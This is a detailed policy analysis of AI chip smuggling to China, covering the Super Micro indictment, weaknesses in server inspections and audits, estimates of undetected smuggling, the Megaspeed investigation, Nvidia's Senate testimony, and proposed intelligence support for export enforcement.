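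Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, two days before agents arrested Liaw and Sun. It already quoted the messages, so they did not come from phones seized during the arrests. Agents could have found them in an online account, on a device at the border, or with somebody who had received them. The indictment also came only three months after the BIS inspection, which is very fast for a case of this size, so agents were probably investigating before the officer arrived. If so, the visit may have mattered more because Sun lied to a federal officer during it than because it tested the warehouse.

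A deception this large also creates witnesses. If 100 people prepared the August audit, any of them could have reported it, and so could the staff of the logistics firm that repacked the real servers. An intelligence agency with a source among them could have told BIS not to rely on the labels. Banks could see less. Payments for the servers passed through financial institutions in New York, but a large customer paying its supplier looks normal.

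### What a count verifies

Counting boxes and matching the serial numbers on their stickers to a list does not prove that the boxes contain working servers. Even a quick look inside may not reveal a replica.

Switching the machine on is a much better test. An inspector can read the serial numbers stored in a running server's electronics and compare those with factory records, instead of relying on a sticker. The inspector can also run a calculation that only the right chips could finish in the time allowed. Nvidia's recent data center chips allow a stronger check, because each can identify itself by signing a random number with a secret key built into the hardware. If the inspector chooses the number and disconnects the server from the network, the signature has to come from a machine in the room. Chip location checks would apply a similar idea to servers that inspectors don't visit.

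An inspector could probably detect the fraud without switching on all 2,107 units. If every unit were a replica, the first test would reveal it. Prosecutors speak of thousands of replicas, and Gerut of hundreds. If there were only 300, a randomly chosen unit would have about an 86% chance of being real, and 20 randomly chosen units would have about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of all being real. Testing 20 units would therefore catch the fraud about 95% of the time. This works only if the inspector chooses the units, because the buyer could offer 20 real ones.

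Such a test takes time, equipment and more power than an ordinary socket supplies, and the BIS officers who make these visits are not usually computer engineers. But testing a few servers would have been far more useful than counting every box.

Even a working server may not be in use. At about 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would need about 21 megawatts before cooling, so an electricity bill would show whether most of them were operating. In this case the bill was unnecessary, because the supposed servers were in boxes in warehouses. At the Earthmade order's price of $281,000 each, they would have been worth about $590 million. A company might store new servers while it finishes a data center, but AI chips lose value quickly, and some of the same boxes were still in storage four months later. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center space.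 An auditor could have checked the leases by calling the landlord or visiting the building.

An audit can also start from the wrong list. Even at $500,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $1.05 billion, well below the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent over the two years. Some of the difference may come from orders placed after August, and the audit may have covered only certain shipments. But an auditor will notice missing servers by starting from the sales records and asking to see each one, not by counting what the customer displays.

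### Why insiders are harder to detect

Investigators can often recognize a new shell company because it lacks a purchase history, a website or a plausible reason to buy servers. Company-1, however, had a long record of orders that a well-known manufacturer had approved. Each delivery and each passed audit made the next delivery look more normal. A screening program that treats large past purchases as reassuring would have rated the company as safer as the alleged smuggling grew.

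Insiders can also make records that seem independent unreliable as checks on one another. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their partners at Company-1 falsified or influenced a purchase order, a statement from the end user, a lease and an audit report. BIS faces the same problem when it asks an exporter for invoices and serial numbers before an inspection. If the person handling the request is part of the scheme, they can tell the buyer which serial numbers the officer will look for. To check a manufacturer's account, BIS needs records that the manufacturer's sales staff can't alter, such as foreign customs entries, utility bills or the chipmaker's own data.

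Repair requests are one possible clue to diversion. When thousands of servers are running, some will fail, so a customer that spends billions and rarely asks for a replacement part is worth questioning. The lack of requests wouldn't prove diversion, since the customer may have its own technicians.

The insiders' other advantage was authority. The indictment suggests that the compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments and that senior people got them moving again, although an outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. More red flags would not have kept senior people from overriding the compliance team. A company can require someone outside the sales department to approve the release of a hold, and can choose auditors without the sales office's involvement. Nvidia announced on November 30 that a new compliance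 officer would report to its chief executive and board, EconoTimes reported. That should protect the officer from sales managers, but it would help less against a director, as Liaw was at Super Micro.

A compliance program is not enough either. In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three departments. None of its founders faced charges in that case. The company had set up an export control program before it was charged, and the program had had almost 20 years to develop by the time of the August audit.

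In other ways, insiders are easier to deal with than shell companies. Liaw lived in California, where agents could arrest him, and a manufacturer has emails, shipping records and employees who can testify. The difficulty is getting someone to use that information in time. If a director overrules a compliance officer's hold, the officer can report the customer directly to BIS, but risks their career by doing so.

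Publicity about other prosecutions apparently did not deter Liaw. In March 2025 a Company-1 executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." That August a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and continued the scheme. If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence of willfulness, because they show he knew people were being arrested for similar conduct.

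### The defendants and the companies today

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, which is hard to reconcile with a plea five weeks earlier. Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. He also pleaded guilty to a count involving obstruction of justice, which was not among the original charges. He must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and two bank accounts in his case are frozen. The court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

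His plea establishes his own guilt but doesn't prove anything against Liaw. His testimony might, because he could explain the messages and say who knew about the replicas.

Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1. He is free on a $5 million bond. The judge first scheduled his trial for November 2, 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defense. A later EconoTimes article gives May 3, 2027 as his next court date. All three charges against him are for conspiracy, so prosecutors have to prove an agreement to break the law but don't have to trace any particular server to China. The export conspiracy charge carries up to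 20 years in prison, and the other two carry five years each.

Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. (He is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname whom Taiwanese prosecutors charged in the Keelung case.) Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he may never stand trial in New York.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun, and said the alleged conduct violated its policies. Liaw resigned from the board the day after the indictment became public. Chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the company had itself been deceived. In August, the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, Constantin reported. The independent directors have opened an investigation, with help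 from a law firm and a consultancy, that also covers the export compliance program.

In a statement quoted in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". If prosecutors are right, losing Nvidia's support did not deter Chinese customers, who took $510 million worth of servers in three weeks. Enforcement did lead to arrests, but they came ten months after those servers had gone.

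## How much smuggling goes undetected

Court records show only the smuggling that investigators found, prosecutors charged and a judge has let the public see. The Super Micro case and the three main cases against shell companies and brokers together involve about $3 billion of chips and servers, although prosecutors have not said that all of the equipment reached China. Researchers' estimates of all smuggling, detected or not, are several times that amount, though their ranges are very wide.

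### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

Each step between a crime and a public charge removes some cases. Suppose investigators notice a quarter of all smuggled chips, prosecutors bring charges over half of those, and half of the charges become public within two years. The public record would then cover about 6% of the chips.

The cases that remain also differ from the ones that drop out, because US prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest. Nearly every American chip case so far involves a person or company in the United States. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who buys servers from a Taiwanese factory and sends them to Shenzhen may never travel anywhere that would extradite him. Grunewald and Fist point out that earlier Chinese trade in restricted American technology rarely led to penalties, largely because the people involved were outside US jurisdiction.

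Brokers are also easier to find than some other smugglers, because they have to attract customers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, examined only diversion cases that went through middlemen. A Chinese company that imported chips only for itself through its own shell company would leave fewer people for a reporter or an agent to talk to.

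Charges also come late. Earthmade's alleged smuggling ended in 2024, but the case became public only in October 2026. A tally of known cases at the start of 2026 would have missed more than $300 million worth of servers. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are probably incomplete for the same reason.

### Estimates of the total

In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In 2023, they had given even odds that the 2024 number would exceed 12,500. They raised their estimate after several news outlets reported much larger deals.

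Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips and confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total.

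The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips per seller. If 75 sellers each sell 17 chips a month, the total is about 15,000 a year. If they each sell 1,000 a month, it is 900,000. Journalists are more likely to hear about big orders, but the biggest smugglers may also be the most careful to avoid journalists.

The model also includes a scenario in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that this was happening in 2024 alongside the smaller trade. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, a single large buyer mattered more in 2025 than that weighting implies. But Grunewald and Fist also warned that their method probably understates how hard smuggling is, because they focused on the ways it could succeed.

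Epoch AI's estimate covers smuggling through the end of 2025 and measures computing power as well as chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

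Epoch AI combined two calculations to get this estimate. One multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and gives a median of about 700,000. The other takes allegations from indictments and news reports, discounts them for errors and for chips that never reached China, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that has become public. Its median is about 530,000.

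Nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If 150,000 detected H100-equivalents remain after the discounts, the true total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

The list also depends heavily on two buyers, the customer in the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, which together account for nearly 90% of the listed computing power. Nobody has charged Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and Epoch AI allows that it may have diverted nothing.

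| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The ranges for Grunewald and Fist and for ChinaTalk come from Epoch AI's account of them. The medians are fairly close, partly because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed their assumptions about sellers. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

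Customs data offers a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, since selling restricted chips is legal in China. At $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 107,000 chips. However, some of the servers may be ordinary, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

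Public documents confirm only a tiny part of this trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research organization C4ADS, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The study counted only chips that the documents named, so these figures are a minimum and can't be scaled up to a total.

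### How the charged cases compare

To compare the estimates with the charges, the calculation below assumes a price of $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost. That is close to what the Chinese universities paid and to the $31,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro.

| | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 140,000 chips (Grunewald and Fist) | 466,000 chips (Epoch AI) |
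| Value at $30,000 each | $4.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Value in the charged cases | About $364 million | $974 million to $2.96 billion |
| Charged share | About 9% | 7% to 21% |

The $364 million for 2024 is made up of Earthmade's $300 million, three months of Hao Global's exports at $20 million a month, and almost $4 million for Janford. It leaves out Super Micro because prosecutors haven't said how much of its customer's equipment reached China that year. The lower figure for the two years together includes only those Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025, worth $510 million. The higher figure includes all $2.5 billion of the customer's purchases, on the assumption that all of them went to China.

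These percentages are very rough, mainly because the smuggling estimates behind them are too. Across Grunewald and Fist's 90% range, the charged share for 2024 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 61%. The percentages also depend on the price assumed per chip. One smuggler reportedly sold 2,400 H100s in China for $120 million, or $50,000 each, and at that price the 140,000 chips would be worth $7 billion.

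The charged values also have problems. Earthmade's total includes some sales from 2023, and Hao Global's includes attempted smuggling. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China. At $30,000 each, those chips account for about $53 million of the $160 million total. The calculation also leaves out smaller American cases and all prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan.

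The comparison with Epoch AI's estimate is also partly circular, because that estimate draws on some of these same cases and assumes that about a quarter of smuggling had come to light. A low share of smuggled chips covered by criminal charges would therefore partly reflect that assumption. Grunewald and Fist's estimate avoids this problem because it starts from sellers in China, although its number of chips per seller is also partly a guess.

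### What a rise in prosecutions means

BIS investigations involving all kinds of goods led to 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before. Most of the known chip cases also date from 2025 or later. This could mean that smugglers are moving more chips, that agents are catching more smugglers, or both.

Charges alone don't show whether smuggling has grown, because the share that prosecutors catch can also change. Suppose they bring charges over 5,000 smuggled chips one year and 10,000 the next. If they caught 5% both years, smuggling doubled from 100,000 chips to 200,000. If their rate rose from 5% to 10%, smuggling stayed at 100,000. Cases also take years, so charges brought in 2026 may reflect smuggling in 2024.

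Both explanations are probably partly right. Epoch AI's median estimate rises by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025. There was a clear reason for smuggling to grow, because in April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips over the following three months. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that enforcement has increased too, but chips are still getting through.

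Prices in China would help to separate the two. If agents were stopping a large share of shipments, sellers would charge more to cover their losses. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that enforcement was then only a minor obstacle. Epoch AI later reported that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. The markup may reflect greater risk, but a shortage of chips would also raise prices.

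Random inspections would measure diversion better than current ones, because officers usually visit the buyers they already suspect. If inspectors checked 500 randomly chosen deliveries and found that buyers had diverted ten, the diversion rate would probably be between 1% and 4%.

### What Megaspeed bought and who used it

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to classify even a very large buyer that officials have investigated for two years. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald estimates that this is more than three times the number of H200s that have entered mainland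 China under the licenses available since December 2025.

Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This remote access was generally lawful before the November 2026 rule as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Smuggling means moving the chips themselves to a prohibited place or owner. A Chinese engineer could use the same model of chip either way, but only smuggling puts the hardware beyond the reach of inspectors in Malaysia.

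Rented chips aren't always abroad, however. According to Chinese financing documents that Bloomberg reported on, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, somebody smuggled the servers into China before Moonshot rented them.

Evidence from Chinese AI models may not show how much smuggling goes undetected either. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the models, but a company could leave such signs by using smuggled chips in Beijing or rented ones in Johor. Epoch AI's estimate excludes remote use. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

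Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the location of its servers, because if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Megaspeed needed licenses for its AI chips even if none of them ever left Malaysia. Kondi describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. None of this establishes who controls the company, since a loan doesn't make Alibaba an owner and data center companies often have small head offices.

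### What Nvidia's inspectors found

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia gave US officials the names of eight data center operators it had visited, but two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's servers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were in those warehouses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia "counted every one."

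The missing chips may therefore have been in storage. Epoch AI values them at about $1.7 billion, a large sum to leave idle while newer models come out. However, Huang says servers often wait weeks or months for installation. If the chips were running, they would have needed more than 60 megawatts, which should show up in electricity records.

Nvidia had trouble with Megaspeed before the audit. Huang told senators in December 2026 that at some point Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Megaspeed's apparent reluctance was a reasonable ground to stop selling, but it doesn't prove that chips were missing, because a customer might also refuse an inspection over a confidentiality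 agreement with its own clients.

### What US and Singaporean authorities have said

The Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of describing an open investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. They said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). They didn't explain what the monitoring was, and it could have been a review of trade records or an intelligence report. The case therefore shows that officials noticed a very large buyer, but not what kind of information they needed to notice it.

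Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June. That month, US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over as lead agency in a criminal investigation.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It is unclear how much of the $4.6 billion in equipment arrived after officials first became suspicious. The criminal investigation may have justified delaying the listing, but Megaspeed knew by June 2025 that US agents were interested in it.

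Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Several news organizations have reported that US and other authorities also suspected Alice Huang of spying for Beijing, but Reuters could not verify this. Two sources told Reuters that US intelligence agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that the evidence so far suggested she had shared information but was not a trained spy. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Jensen Huang said he did not believe it.

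These suspicions don't show that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but they matter for oversight because Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with her and told senators that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. Anyone at Nvidia who doubted this customer would have been questioning a business close to the chief executive. Huang denied giving her sensitive information about Nvidia.

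Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told *The Information* that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. That would be more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. It says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. In November 2026 it announced that it was investigating its own export practices (AFP, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). No court has tested either side's claims.

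### Nvidia's changed position

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, Quartz reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him before Congress that year: "It's happening. It's a fact."

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgment of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so, and that Nvidia had never knowingly broken the export rules.

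Huang's testimony makes his earlier denials harder to defend. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. He was still denying any evidence of diversion in May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. An investigation isn't proof, so the denial may have been literally true of what he had seen, but it gave investors and lawmakers no hint that officials suspected one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia.

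Huang blamed a complicated supply chain, in which smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer." That fits the Janford and Hao Global cases, where the smugglers bought from American resellers. It fits Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia reportedly sold to the company directly and made it a Cloud Partner, an official status that shows other businesses it has Nvidia's approval. In Singapore, the chief executive of another Cloud Partner, Aperia, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia could have asked both companies for customer contracts and electricity bills before giving them that status.

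Nvidia inspects some large orders, but a single visit may not be enough. Epoch AI notes that one order, for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation. The buyer's broker had rented space in a Malaysian data center for the inspection, and the chips left for China some weeks later. Dent (October 2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had reportedly pointed out gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

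*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties were skeptical. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, told Huang she didn't know whether the problem was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence." John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether the affair with an executive of a company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips had raised any red flags, and Huang said it had not. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about smuggling, and asked "why our government let him do that."

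The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Some senators also called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. Teter had testified the day before, and AP said his account contradicted Huang's.

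## Proposals for more intelligence support, and objections to them

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for BIS and the intelligence community to work more closely together on enforcing the chip controls, but, as Chung pointed out, the plan did not explain how. It is unclear what has happened since. The best-documented regular exchange between them is the Commerce Screening System, which BIS built with the National Security Agency and began using nine months before the plan. The agencies may also have secret joint projects. The 57 enforcement analysts in the 2027 budget request would give BIS more people to read intelligence, but no agency would have to produce more of it.

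### Chung's joint team

Chung would start with about ten intelligence officers working alongside BIS's enforcement staff. They would come from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes satellite images), and the Treasury's financial intelligence office. Chung argues that the agency heads could agree to this among themselves, without a new law or a larger budget. But each agency would lose people who already work on computing and smuggling.

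Ten officers would be only a quarter of the number of analysts BIS had in December 2024, but their access to intelligence matters more than their number. Suppose a BIS analyst finds that a Hong Kong trading company paid for servers ordered by Larkfield Compute, the fictional buyer in Malaysia. Today the analyst might send an intelligence agency a question about the company and wait for an emailed reply. An officer from that agency working alongside the analyst could search its existing reports that afternoon and ask colleagues to watch the company from then on. An imagery specialist could check whether Larkfield's supposed data center has any cooling equipment.

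Chung also wants a larger unit in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which now mostly checks whether agencies' cases overlap. The unit would have teams to choose targets and vet buyers, and another to collect and analyze information with help from companies and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Chung cites the Treasury as a precedent because it built its own staff to disrupt terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks. But the Treasury could rely on banks' duty to report suspicious payments, and nobody has a comparable duty to report where servers go after a sale.

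The team would also know less about American companies. Intelligence agencies may collect information on them only within strict limits, and normally leave an American company's name out of reports unless a reader asks for it and gives a reason. A report on a buyer in Shenzhen might therefore have described Janford or Hao Global only as a US company. The FBI can investigate Americans directly, but Chung doesn't name it among the agencies that would send officers.

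Intelligence agencies assign their translators, satellites and case officers partly according to the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified list. Chung wants the White House and the Director of National Intelligence to make export enforcement a priority on it. This could achieve more than sending ten officers to BIS, who can only pass on what their agencies collect. However, agencies would have to take translators off other subjects, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had changed the list.

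Chung also proposes that an intelligence team continuously add companies with Chinese government connections to the Unverified List. BIS would probably have to amend its rules first, because such a company might have passed its end-use check. Many Chinese companies also have government ties, so the list could grow until exporters stopped treating it as a useful warning. Under the existing rules, officials could instead use the same intelligence to decide which companies to visit first.

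Chung also suggests declassifying general warnings for companies, such as how smugglers tend to name shell companies, where diverted goods change hands and what suspicious buying patterns look like. He compares this to the US release of intelligence about Russia's military buildup before the invasion of Ukraine. But smugglers can adapt to a warning more easily than Russia could hide an army. A smuggler who reads that officials distrust certain company names can register a company under a different name within days. Warnings would stay useful longer if they described things that are expensive to change, such as a data center's power supply. Officials could also brief the main server makers privately, though at Super Micro the people briefed might have included one of the alleged smugglers.

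### What the Senate intelligence bill would create

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would put intelligence officers in the Commerce Department, but mainly to protect it from foreign spies rather than to support export enforcement. Section 606 would require the Director of National Intelligence to seek an agreement with the Commerce Secretary to set up a counterintelligence office in the department by January 1, 2028. Commerce has good reason to want this protection, because its files include companies' trade secrets and the names of buyers it suspects.

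The office would be part of the Secretary's office. The Director of National Intelligence would appoint its head for three years, and the Secretary would choose a deputy with experience at Commerce. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of staff.

Some of the office's duties could help BIS. It would deliver finished intelligence related to the department's work "without delay" and let Commerce experts without security clearances share what they know with the agencies. It could also have communications equipment for material up to top secret, and Chung says BIS needs more of that equipment. But Chung's team would trace shell companies, choose buyers for inspection and help agents with cases, and section 606 does not give the office those jobs. The office's place beside the Secretary could also be a problem. Unnamed insiders told CBS News that Commerce's leaders impeded smuggling investigations.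 If they are right, agents would want intelligence to reach them without passing through the Secretary's office.

Other parts of the bill show that Congress could do more for BIS. Section 607 urges the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign cybercriminals, such as the operators of scam centers, a priority in the same classified framework that Chung wants to use. Section 805 requires intelligence support for the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The public bill has no similar section for BIS, although the committee also wrote a classified annex. Section 609 would clarify that the director can share intelligence with federal agencies outside the intelligence community, including BIS, but the director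 would decide what to share.

Section 701 resembles Chung's idea of warning companies. It would create a three-year program for sharing intelligence with the developers of the most advanced AI models, with procedures for removing details that reveal a source. But companies could use the information only against foreign actors who exploit American AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. Warning server makers about false buyers would probably require a separate program.

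### An assessment 90 days before each license

Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to give the President and the congressional intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before Commerce grants a license for AI technology. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence community, would prepare it in coordination with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The section covers everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090, along with chipmaking equipment and the weights of American AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It sets no minimum quantity, so even a license for one replacement server would need an assessment.

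Most of each assessment's ten parts would cover the recipient country, including its export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and any suspected transfers of AI technology to them. Another would explain how the intelligence agencies will check that the recipient follows the license's conditions. That would be useful for H200 sales to China, because BIS hasn't specified how it will confirm what applicants certify.

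The waiting period alone would use up the 90 days that the law generally allows for deciding on an application. If the council needed 30 days to write an assessment, Commerce couldn't grant the license until day 120 at the earliest. The bill gives the council no deadline, so a backlog there would delay the license further.

The number of licenses for AI technology is unclear, so the table gives rough estimates of how much work the section could create. The estimates assume that each assessment takes 20 working days of analysts' time and that BIS receives about 40,000 applications of all kinds a year.

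| AI technology licenses a year | Share of all applications | Analysts needed full-time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% | About 9 |
| 400 | 1% | About 35 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | About 87 |

At 400 licenses a year, the government would need almost as many people to write assessments as BIS had enforcement analysts in December 2024. The number of licenses could easily reach the hundreds, because the November 2026 rule added five countries and section 709 also covers chipmaking equipment. Analysts could reuse much of their work on a country, but the bill seems to require a separate assessment for every license.

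A more practical version would require an annual assessment for each country, with a supplement for large orders. The November rule's threshold for data centers, equivalent to about 760 H200s, could define a large order. Congress would still learn about the risks in Malaysia, for example, but a small, low-risk sale there wouldn't have to wait three months.

Even then, section 709 would miss most smuggling, because smugglers avoid applying for licenses. It would also miss exempt sales to the United Arab Emirates, although the bill does require an assessment before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The delay could also encourage the administration to replace more licenses with exemptions.

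The bill also doesn't require anyone to send the assessment to BIS. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to write the assessment, so it doesn't expressly forbid Commerce from granting a license without one.

### Where the bills stand

S. 4615 has been on the Senate's calendar since May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version on July 20. The committee's announcement highlights more funding for AI models in intelligence work, stronger counterintelligence, and better use of public and commercially available information. Better use of that information could help agencies trace shell companies. The announcement doesn't mention a Commerce office or license assessments. Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote. Congress passed the fiscal 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defense bill and could do so again.

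The annual defense bill is further along. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to add three export control bills. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time Scott had signaled support for the three bills. The final text had not come out by December 4.

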